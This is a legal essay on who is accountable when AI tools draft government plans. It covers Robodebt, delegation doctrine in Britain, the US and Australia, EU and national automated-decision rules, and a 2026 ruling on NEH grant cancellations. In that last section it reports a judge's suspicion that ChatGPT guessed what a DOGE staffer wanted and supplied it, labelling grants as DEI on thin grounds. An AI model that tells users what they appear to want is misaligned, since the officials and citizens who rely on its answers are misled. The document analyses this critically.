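The scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh count the debts the government pursued rather than the money it collected, and give figures of A$1.7 billion and 433,000 people. They also cite testimony from mothers that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2020 the government settled a class action, for A$1.2 billion according to The Canberra Times, and cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging.

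The Royal Commission called the in-house lawyers' approach "remarkably passive" and found it striking how little attention so many of them had paid to the legislation. The two inquiries disagreed about individual blame. The Royal Commission had found that several of the six people it referred, including Musolino, had been dishonest or had knowingly misled others. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by only two of them: Withnell, for misleading Social Services, and Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, for misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, Campbell and Musolino, but noted in Musolino's case that its job was to look for dishonesty, not to judge whether she had done her work with enough skill and care.

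Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution, because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial and the commission considered the remaining evidence too weak. Both had already retired from the public service. The commission had declined to investigate in 2024 and reconsidered only after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that the commission then heard 39 witnesses in private. The objection has some force, because the public can read the commission's conclusions about which witnesses were believable but could not watch them testify.

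The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point when it goes to ministers. It also proposed that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not. The government accepted 49 recommendations in full and seven in principle. The CPSU, the union that represents the agency's staff, lists the recommendation on attaching legal advice among the seven in its *Government response Robodebt Royal Commission Report*. By February 2026, the prime minister's department had reported that it had implemented that recommendation and most of those on government lawyers.

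The public may still not see the advice. The Canberra Times' *Govt responds to robodebt royal commission* reported that the Royal Commission also wanted to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, but the government refused. Australia still had no general law on automated decisions in November 2026. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reported that month that a member's bill was before the lower house and that the government had set no date for its own draft.

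### Should counsel certify what they reviewed?

The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers the most obvious safeguard to be attaching to any such proposal an independent lawyer's formal opinion that the measure complies with the law. It thinks that with competent independent advice, ministers would very likely not have approved Robodebt without new legislation, if at all. That seems right, though Social Services already had sound advice in 2014. Attaching the advice would have made the bigger difference, because ministers would have seen the lawyers' own words instead of an official's summary.

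A lawyer's certificate for an AI-drafted schedule would be more useful if it set out the limits of the review, because a bare statement that the plan complies with the law is too broad to help. Counsel might certify that they read version 3 of the schedule, checked the 40 formal decisions for legal power, procedure and consultation, and did not examine the other 560 steps, the dates, the data, the order of closures or the instructions given to the tool. The minister would then find it hard to claim that counsel had approved the order of closures. The agency could also publish most of the certificate without revealing the legal advice, although its lawyers might worry about weakening their claim to privilege.

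One objection is that certificates become routine, and Robodebt supports it. The proposal went to Cabinet with a checklist that covered whether the measure needed legislation. It was one of 51 social services proposals in that budget round, which ministers considered in meetings that lasted hours at a time over several weeks. Ministers relied on the checklist because senior officials had signed it off, and the commission accepted that they lacked the time, and in most cases the ability, to reopen the questions it covered. If a department produced hundreds of AI-drafted plans a year, counsel would probably paste the same paragraph into every certificate.

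Better wording on the checklist would help a little. The Royal Commission recommended that it make obvious who was giving the legal advice, what the advice was, and which legal risks it covered. Lawyers could also be required to write out the question they were asked and their most serious remaining doubt, which are harder to copy from one plan to the next. A lawyer under pressure might narrow the review until no doubt remained, but a reader could at least see how narrow it was.

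The objection also overlooks that asking for a certificate would not alarm anyone if every plan needed one. Musolino thought that Golightly resisted a full review because the minister would learn that the department had asked for one, and might take this as a sign of doubt.

The list of things counsel did not check may be the most valuable part, but only if someone acts on it. Beside each item, the agency could name the official who checked it or record that nobody did. In the invented schedule, an honest entry beside "order of closures" would have been "nobody", and the minister would have read it before he signed.

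## Who has the legal power to decide

A record that nobody chose the order of closures could be evidence of a legal fault as well as carelessness. A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, and lawyers call anything it does beyond them ultra vires. When a statute gives a choice to a named office, the office-holder normally has to make that choice and can't pass it to someone else without authority. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025) includes this among the standard rules that English courts apply when they review official decisions. Parliament presumably had a reason for picking that office, such as its expertise or the fact that voters can remove a minister, and quietly handing over the choice would defeat that reason.

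The rule covers only a small part of the invented benefits agency's schedule. A statute might require the minister to approve the closure of any office that serves claimants, and such approvals are among the schedule's 40 formal decisions. The other 560 steps rest on the agency's general power to run itself, and statutes seldom name the official who must pick a removal date. A claimant who argued that the tool had taken the minister's decision would have to challenge one of the 40. The closure of the coastal office probably qualifies, but the two months without a counter may not, because no single step creates that gap.

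### Britain: officials who act as the minister

British law has a broad exception that comes from a 1943 case. Wartime regulations let the Commissioners of Works requisition property, and a senior official used this power to take over a factory belonging to Carltona, a food company. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition, reasoning that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one in person. Parpworth (2020), in *Held to account*, describes the resulting Carltona principle as an implied delegation to a subordinate. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, adds that it differs from delegation in the usual legal sense. The official acts in the minister's name, the law treats the decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. In an essay on the Bar Council's website, Illingworth quotes a statement of the principle that limits it to a member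 of the minister's department "for whom he accepts responsibility".

Parliament can still require a minister to decide in person. Parpworth discusses the case of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician whom the government detained without trial in 1973. A minister of state, one rank below the secretary of state, had made the order. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the secretary of state had to consider such an order personally, because Adams's liberty was at stake and the legislation dealt separately with making an order and signing one. The detention was therefore unlawful, and the court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape from it. Closing an office is much less serious, so a court would probably let an official decide it.

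The principle fits software badly. An official belongs to the department, can learn what the minister wants, and faces discipline if she ignores it. For a calculation, it seems fair to argue that the minister answers to Parliament either way, and that Parliament hardly cares whether a clerk or a computer got a date wrong. But the same argument, applied to a choice about which claimants should wait, would let a minister pass his discretion to anything he was willing to answer for. A minister under pressure to save money might hand over many such choices.

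It is easier to treat software as an instrument, like a calculator, that an official uses to reach her own decision, so that no power changes hands. Sales gives a reason to doubt that this works for AI, which he separates from simpler aids such as a computerised decision tree. He observes that AI itself seems to come between any human agency and the result, because even well-informed people can't predict its output. An official who uses a decision tree can know beforehand which answer each set of facts will produce. If she asks a language model for a 24-month schedule, she finds out what it contains only by reading it, so she can make the choices in it her own only by examining them afterwards.

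Sinclair's (2025) thesis, *The application of judicial review doctrines to automated administration*, tests Carltona and four other English doctrines against automation. It concludes that some adapt well, while others require things of a decision-maker that the technology may be unable to provide. For an AI-drafted plan, the instrument view is probably the best reading of Carltona, but it requires an official to make the decision. The principle allows a fairly junior official to decide on the minister's behalf, but in the invented example there may be no official who decides.

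### The United States: subordinates, outsiders and rubber stamps

American courts put more weight on whether the person who receives the power belongs to the agency. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of the established telephone companies' networks their rivals could use. One test was whether lack of access would "impair" a rival's ability to offer its service. The FCC provisionally found impairment nationwide for the switches that served homes and small businesses. It left state commissions to find exceptions and gave them almost unlimited discretion over how to define a market.

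The FCC argued that an agency may delegate its powers unless Congress forbids it. The D.C. Circuit accepted this only for delegation to the agency's own subordinates, and held that an agency needs affirmative authority from Congress to hand a decision to an outside body, private or public. The court reasoned that the agency clearly remains responsible when a subordinate acts, but that outsiders make it less clear who is accountable and may pursue their own goals. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, recalls that the earlier cases looked like "a confusing mess" to him as a law clerk, and credits the opinion with bringing order to them.

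Outsiders can still take part in three ways. An agency can make a permit depend on another body's approval, if that approval is reasonably connected to the agency's own decision. It can use an outsider to gather facts. It can also ask for advice and policy recommendations, provided it makes the final decision itself. But it may not "rubber-stamp" someone else's decision and call it advice, even if it vaguely claims to have the last word. The FCC had offered to rule on complaints about the states' decisions, but gave no assurance of when, or whether, it would respond.

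Advice is the closest legal category for an AI tool's work, so the agency may use as much AI as it likes if an official makes the final decision. The tool is neither a subordinate officer nor an outside body, although the company that sells it is certainly an outsider. The court's reason for trusting subordinates arguably extends to software on the agency's own computers, since only the agency could be responsible for it. But the court's worry about outsiders with other goals also applies, because a tool may follow an instruction to keep rent low that no one in authority ever approved.

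It can be hard to tell whether that happened, as with SweetREX. HUD was in a better position than the FCC, because its officials could reverse any recommendation before it took effect. But a default deletion in a row that nobody opened seems no different from a rubber stamp. The people who wrote the tool's instructions may raise a harder question than the software does. The DOGE staff who wrote the criteria were subordinates if they answered to HUD's leaders, but if they took direction from elsewhere, HUD needed to adopt their criteria as its own.

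The Supreme Court has since accepted a fairly passive kind of approval. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld an arrangement in which a private company projects the cost of telephone subsidies, and the figures take effect unless the FCC acts within 14 days. The court found that the company was subordinate to the FCC, which kept the final say. Government lawyers could cite this decision in defence of a default like SweetREX's. But the company produces financial projections under detailed FCC rules, so it has far less discretion than a tool that assesses whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its benefits.

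#### Can existing American doctrine cope?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can legally give decisions to machine-learning systems if they use them responsibly. Under the US Constitution, Congress may give an agency power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Coglianese and Lehr point out that a machine-learning system needs a mathematically precise goal to run, so officials have to specify what they want more exactly than Congress usually does. Software also lacks the self-interest that makes judges suspicious of private companies with public powers.

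Their argument works well for some planning tools. Suppose the benefits agency's tool searches for the schedule with the lowest total of rent plus a penalty for every month that a claimant goes without a counter. Closing the coastal office two months early leaves 6,700 people without a counter for two months, or 13,400 person-months. Keeping it open for those two months would cost $40,000 in rent, so the tool will schedule the early closure whenever the penalty is below about $3 per person-month. An official who sets the penalty at $2 has therefore chosen to leave those claimants without a counter for two months. The software carries out her choice, and a committee can ask her to explain it.

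Coglianese and Lehr's argument that algorithms can pass the legal test for delegation relies on the algorithms having precise goals. They wrote before agencies could draft with language models, which don't have such goals, so the argument is much weaker here. In SweetREX's instructions, for example, phrases such as "unduly burden" don't specify how to weigh a landlord's costs against a tenant's safety. The model has to weigh them each time it answers, possibly differently for each section. Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion also depends partly on how lenient American delegation law is. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for giving an agency too much power since 1935, so passing the test is only modestly reassuring.

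Ascher, who criticised the transport department's plan, offers a more practical standard in another essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). He compares language models to junior employees, whose managers have to review their work properly, but notes that the models lack an employee's judgement, grasp of context and professional accountability. He also says that agencies shouldn't use a model where checking its answer would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one precedent, but would struggle to check a claim that it fits all of them.

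Ascher leaves delegation law aside, but his test helps distinguish taking a tool's advice from rubber-stamping it. An official can check in minutes whether two dates leave the coast without a counter. She can't check that the tool found the fairest order for moving 30 offices, because there are more than 10³² possible orders. But she could ask the tool for three schedules that favour different goals and choose between them. That would be a real decision and take her perhaps a day.

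### Does a decision need a mind?

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.157 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to cancel. In December he received a letter in a deputy commissioner's name, in which the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as including interest, by 30 January. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed most of the interest.

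An officer had entered some details into a template and sent the letter without reading it. He said he had never decided anything about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so large a sum. Pintarich argued that the office had used up its power when it sent the letter, so its later refusal was beyond its power.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges agreed with Pintarich that the tax office's letter appeared to cancel his interest, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. They found that the letter was an outward act, but that no one had reached a conclusion to cancel the interest. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought the circumstances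 were unusual and unlikely to recur often.

Justice Kerr disagreed, and he especially doubted that prediction. Departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, he wrote, and the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would have understood the letter as a decision. An official who dictates a letter and signs the typist's faulty version without checking it has still made a decision, and Kerr saw no difference when a template produces the fault. He also worried about the bank, which had relied on the letter when it lent money.

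The majority's ruling stands because Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). The ruling may apply only narrowly, because the majority called the need for a mental process a general statement that might not suit every issue, and the case involved a careless human rather than a fully automated system. *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article that uses the case to study automation, argues for a flexible and modern reading of the word "decision".

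The majority's reasoning could help either side in a dispute over an AI-drafted plan. The judges agreed that the tax officer had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but treated the interest as a separate matter that needed its own conclusion. Similarly, a minister who signs a 600-line schedule may have decided to adopt it without deciding each of the 40 formal matters in it. A claimant could use this reasoning to challenge the closure of her office. But if the schedule promised her a home visit and the agency regretted the promise, the agency could argue that a tool had written the line and nobody had considered it.

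Kerr's test would stop the agency from disowning its own document, but it wouldn't make the closure lawful. A court could find that the minister had made a decision and still set it aside because he ignored something the statute required him to consider.

#### Statutes that supply the missing decision-maker

Australia's parliament has sometimes avoided the problem with a deeming clause, which treats a computer's output as an official's decision. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which is closer to the benefits agency's case, lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions under social security law and treats those decisions as the department head's own.

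A deeming clause, which attributes a computer's output to an official, settles whose decision it is, so a claimant knows whom to appeal against. But it covers only the decisions its statute describes, so a clause about individual benefit decisions wouldn't extend to a national schedule of office closures. It also doesn't supply reasons, and the named official has, by design, not considered the matter. And it doesn't make an unlawful method lawful. Robodebt's income averaging would have been unlawful even if an official had done every calculation by hand.

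Germany's legislature was more cautious. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding ruling on a particular case) fully automatically only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. A benefit set by a fixed formula could qualify, but the order of closures could not, because choosing an order involves discretion.

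But section 35a applies only when no human takes part. It doesn't apply if an official signs a plan in which a tool made a hundred discretionary choices, however little of it she read. It also covers only administrative acts, and a general schedule usually isn't one. The restriction is therefore easy to avoid, though other rules still require German authorities to exercise their discretion properly, and a court could examine whether the official did so.

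#### Italy's teachers

The European case closest to a national plan came from Italian schools. After a 2015 reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts across the country. Some had to move to distant provinces although lower-ranked colleagues got posts nearer home. These teachers could not get an understandable explanation from the ministry, and they took the ministry to court.

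In two 2019 rulings, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted the use of algorithms in principle and set conditions. The authority must make the algorithm's workings and criteria fully knowable, so that the people affected can understand them and a judge can review them. The decision must be attributable to the office that holds the legal power, and that office must be able to check that the result is logical and lawful. The court also drew on European law for the principles that an algorithm shouldn't be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects a person and must not discriminate.

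The court's position on discretion shifted between the rulings. In April it held that officials can't leave discretion to the software and must exercise it earlier, when they design the rules. In December it saw no reason to bar algorithms from discretionary decisions, provided the safeguards were in place. The April approach suits the tool with a penalty of $2 per person-month, because an official set that figure before the tool ran. The condition that the office must be able to check the result suits language models better, since most of their choices appear only in the output. But a language model might well fail the condition that its criteria be knowable, because even if the agency published all its instructions, a judge still wouldn't know why the model put the coast before the hills.

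### When following a score lets it decide

Most of these rules assume that the tool's work can be separated from the official's decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what happens when the formal decision adds almost nothing to the tool's output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked what information SCHUFA held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

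The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. SCHUFA's lawyers could point out that the company had only calculated a number and that somebody else had refused the loan.

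In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The CJEU was also concerned that treating the score as merely a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would owe the loan applicant, OQ, no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

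The ruling depends heavily on that factual finding, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out. A lender that often departed from the score would be in a different position. But a high rate of agreement doesn't logically prove that a lender relies on the score. A careful lender might assess each application independently and still agree with the score 95 times out of 100 because the score is accurate. It would help to know what the lender did when the score was wrong.

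#### What counsel's review adds

Counsel's review of a plan looks weak by this standard. A bank employee's power to grant a loan despite a bad score didn't stop the score from being a decision, and counsel can't even choose another order of closures. They can say that the minister may lawfully close the coastal office in month 9, but closing it in month 11 would also be lawful. Even a careful review therefore can't turn the tool's proposed timing into a human decision.

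The minister's signature could do that, if he or an official acting for him considered the timing. If the agency adopts the tool's order in almost every case and checks only for legal faults, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the choice is made when the tool produces its draft. A similar gap in protection would also arise. A claimant who asks the agency why the coast goes first would learn that the tool proposed it, and the company that built the tool would reply that it only supplies software.

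A court couldn't simply apply the ruling to the schedule, though. Article 22 concerns decisions about identifiable people, and SCHUFA had evaluated OQ as an individual. The score in that case also came from a separate company, and the CJEU tied its concern about evasion to cases with three parties. The benefits agency runs the tool itself and has no separate company to blame for the instructions. A court could still follow the ruling's reasoning by looking at how much an output influences the result instead of accepting the label "preparatory". British, American and Australian judges don't have to adopt this approach, but it is compatible with the D.C. Circuit's refusal to accept a rubber stamp as a final decision.

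### Which AI rules reach a national schedule?

Governments have also written rules specifically for automated systems, but most of these don't cover a plan that affects 200,000 people, because they protect people from decisions made about them individually or apply only to a list of uses. To see the difference, suppose the tool also sorts the 6,700 coastal claimants into those who can travel to the regional centre and those who will get home visits, using their age, health records and missed appointments.

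| Rules | What they cover | The whole schedule | Sorting the coastal claimants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Outside | Inside if staff simply follow the tool |
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Listed uses, including assessing people's eligibility for essential public services | Outside | Probably inside |
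| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services | Arguably inside | Inside |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Systems that make, or help to make, administrative decisions about clients | Probably outside | Inside |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions about a person without meaningful human involvement | Outside | Inside if nobody really checks |

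Article 22 doesn't cover the closure itself, because the agency closes the office to everyone without evaluating anyone. But the sorting tool judges each claimant's health and reliability, and a mistake could leave a disabled man without help. If staff book visits straight from the tool's list, the sorting would probably count as a decision under the CJEU's reasoning. The agency would then need one of the Article 22 exceptions and, because the tool uses health data, either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

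The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, whether or not a human takes part in the decision. The duties for these uses now apply from December 2027. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. It doesn't include planning which offices to close. A provider can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as the sorting does. Some employment decisions are also on the list, so the same tool could fall under the Act if it rated counter staff's performance to decide which of them to transfer.

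A lesser duty in the AI Act might apply to the published schedule. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A lawyer's review might therefore exempt the agency from telling claimants that a tool wrote the plan, even though she never looked at the order of closures.

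M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025, is the most likely to cover a whole plan. It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI that significantly affects access to critical government services. Closing the only nearby counter for two months could qualify as such an effect. That would depend largely on whether the tool's output was a "principal basis" for the closure. An agency might say the real basis was the minister's policy of moving to regional centres, and a claimant might answer that the policy didn't put the coast first.

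The same argument could arise over SweetREX if HUD used its findings to delete rules on who qualifies for housing assistance. Outsiders can't tell whether HUD ever classified the tool as high-impact. The memorandum is also an instruction from one part of the executive branch to others, and probably gives a tenant or claimant no grounds to sue.

Canada's directive is stricter than the GDPR in that it applies to systems that merely assist an official, so an agency can't escape it by putting a person at the end of the process. But it covers only administrative decisions about clients. The sorting qualifies, and so might a tool that recommends which claimants must re-register or lose their payments. A schedule of office closures doesn't qualify, because it is a decision about the offices.

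Britain's 2025 act replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, although tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved, so a token signature is not enough. These rules still apply only to decisions about a particular person, so they would not cover the two months without a counter, even if a minister signed the schedule without reading it.

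This pattern is sensible because someone whom a system has wrongly labelled needs a personal remedy, whereas a general plan affects many people at once and has traditionally been left to parliament, consultation and the ordinary courts. But those older checks rest on the assumption that an official weighed the plan before adopting it. An agency could follow all five rules in the table when it sorts the coastal claimants, and none would clearly require anyone to ask why the claimants' office had to close before the new one opened.

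## What a signature proves

The minister's signature on the invented benefits agency's schedule may be the only evidence that an official considered the plan. People tend to infer from the signature that the document is authentic, that the minister had the power to order what it contains, and that he made the decision.

A signature is good evidence that a document is authentic, which is its main purpose. It can't establish that an official had the legal power to act, because an official without that power can sign just as easily. A court settles that question by reading the statute. A signature is also weak evidence that the minister made the decision, particularly when he can adopt 600 machine-drafted steps in the few seconds it takes to sign.

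### Looking behind the signature

The leading American cases on this problem concern fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the secretary of agriculture, Henry Wallace, set the maximum fees that market agencies could charge there, which the law allowed only after a full hearing. An acting secretary heard the oral argument, but Wallace signed the order. The agencies claimed that he had not read the evidence or considered their arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him.

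In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that an order by Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace would be invalid if he had made it without considering the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it. By analogy, an official could probably let software sort the evidence too. If she has read only the software's summary, it is less clear that she has appraised the evidence.

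Wallace later testified that he had dipped into the record and taken the agencies' briefs home to read. The Court struck down his order in 1938 for another reason: the agencies had not had a fair chance to answer the government's claims. He then fixed the fees again, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court said he should never have had to answer those questions. Courts don't question judges about how they reached a decision, and the justices thought officials deserved the same respect.

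Under the two rulings, an official must consider the matter, but a challenger normally can't question him to find out whether he did. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute about a motorway through a Memphis park, the Court allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. It said questioning might also be necessary when officials had made no formal findings at the time of the decision.

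The presumption of regularity makes the challenger's task harder. Without clear evidence to the contrary, courts assume that officials have done their duty properly. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), for example, the Supreme Court presumed that a State Department official who had approved the sale of seized German patents knew the relevant facts.

This presumption is sensible for ordinary paperwork, since a government that had to prove the care behind every letter would get little done. But it assumes that a person drafted the document, a superior read at least some of it, and one of them would have noticed anything absurd. That assumption is less safe when software drafts the document in minutes. A claimant who believes that nobody considered the coastal closure needs clear evidence of that, and most of it will be in the agency's files.

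### Signing through others and signing late

An official doesn't have to sign a document by hand. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that gives the executive branch legal advice, addressed this in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature Be Affixed to It* (2005). It concluded that the President may tell a subordinate to affix his signature to a bill, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. It stressed that he may not delegate the decision to approve the bill.

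On this view, a signature can be valid when someone else writes it for the official, and signing by hand doesn't show that the official made the decision. The dispute about Joe Biden's autopen is similar. In June 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation into whether aides had used it to issue decisions Biden had not made, and Biden replied that he had made the decisions himself.

An official with the authority to make a decision can also adopt a defective one afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule bringing e-cigarettes under federal tobacco law. Leslie Kux, a career official, signed it, and vaping businesses argued that under the Constitution only a properly appointed officer could issue such a rule. Scott Gottlieb, the FDA's commissioner, reviewed the rule and ratified it in 2019. In *Moose Jooce v. FDA* (2020), the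 D.C. Circuit held that his ratification cured any defect, so it didn't have to decide whether Kux had lacked authority.

Ratification works well for a rule, because the rule is still in force and the ratifier can still refuse to adopt it. It works badly for the coastal closure, because if the minister first considers the order of closures in month 14, the claimants have already spent their two months without a counter. He can then only approve what happened or admit a mistake. The ratifier must also have had the power to make the decision himself, so ratification can't validate something that no official could lawfully do.

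### The humanities grants

These questions came up together in a case about ChatGPT. In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. Her ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, came in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH*, a suit brought by three scholarly associations, a writers' organisation and seven scholars and writers.

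Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award the grants, but the chair must normally wait for the advice of a council of private citizens. Expert panels and staff have usually also assessed a proposal before it reaches the chair. Cancellations were rare. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about two decades, could remember only a couple, where recipients had broken the terms.

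On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion", "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". In response, NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, but cancelled none. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

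#### The prompt

Fox next looked for reasons to cancel grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". He entered the short description of each one into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to "Begin with 'Yes.' or 'No.' followed by a brief explanation." The prompt included no other instructions and no definition of DEI, and Fox didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

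The words "at all" made the test extremely broad, and 120 characters leave room for only about 20 words of reasoning. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling exhibition, repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of the laws of classical Rome. It also answered yes for preserving old Boston Pops recordings, because they shared "valuable cultural heritage". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is plausible but speculative, and the breadth of the question alone could explain many of the answers.

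#### The acting chairman

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings and presented the lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. McDonald, who was about to put his name to the cancellations, was also the agency's general counsel, according to ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs. Nobody told him that AI had written the reasons. He later testified that he didn't think AI was suitable for the job, and agreed that some of the reasons made no sense.

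On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that "We're getting pressure from the top" and that DOGE would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had put no such pressure on them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied the next day that DOGE should let funding continue for any project whose explanation in the spreadsheet made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision".

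Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40 from the Biden years, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington.

DOGE staff wrote the cancellation notices, and Fox sent them from email accounts outside the NEH. Each ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", the usual form of a typed signature. McDonald said he had not typed it and presumed that DOGE had. In one version, the stated reasons were that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy required the change. The notice didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. McDonald's name therefore appeared under reasons other than those DOGE had used to pick the grants.

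| What a recipient might infer from the signature | What the evidence showed |
| --- | --- |
| The notice came from McDonald | He let DOGE use his name, but DOGE wrote the notice and Fox sent it |
| McDonald had the power to cancel the grant | A chairperson may act on particular breaches, but the statute doesn't allow mass cancellation for ideological reasons |
| McDonald decided to cancel it | Fox and Cavanaugh decided, in some cases against his advice |

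#### Three violations

McMahon held that the cancellations were ultra vires (beyond legal authority) because DOGE had made the decisions and Congress had given it no power over NEH grants. The government couldn't rely on the president's orders, because they told DOGE's teams to advise agency heads. The government's lawyers had also told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was purely advisory.

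McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon wrote that his name on the notices was "a fig leaf". She rejected his testimony because of his email, and because he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others that seemed similar.

She also found two breaches of the Constitution. Under the First Amendment, a government that funds private scholarship may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the views expressed. By her count, DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because it associated them with DEI. It had also targeted grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, which she treated as a separate violation.

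The other breach was of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Fox had not told ChatGPT to avoid characteristics such as race, religion and sex. In hundreds of cases, the only reason ChatGPT gave was that a project concerned a particular group. It labelled a documentary on the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. When the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him, Fox agreed with that label, saying the film was "focused on a singular race".

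Only the ruling that DOGE lacked power depended on who made the decision. If McDonald had gone through the lists himself, applied the same tests and typed his own name, the cancellations would still have violated the First and Fifth Amendments. A later ratification by him or his successor would have failed for the same reason.

#### "The devil made me do it"

The government argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument and held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government couldn't produce an example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason and sparing the grant. She added that courts punish lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI, even though those lawyers could offer the same excuse.

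An agency that bought a finished planning tool would probably still be responsible for the resulting plan, even if it wrote neither the prompt nor the criterion, because it chose the tool and adopted the output. Careful review would not have helped the government shift responsibility to ChatGPT either, since an official who checks an answer and keeps it has adopted it as her own. Even if she keeps it without checking, she has still acted on it.

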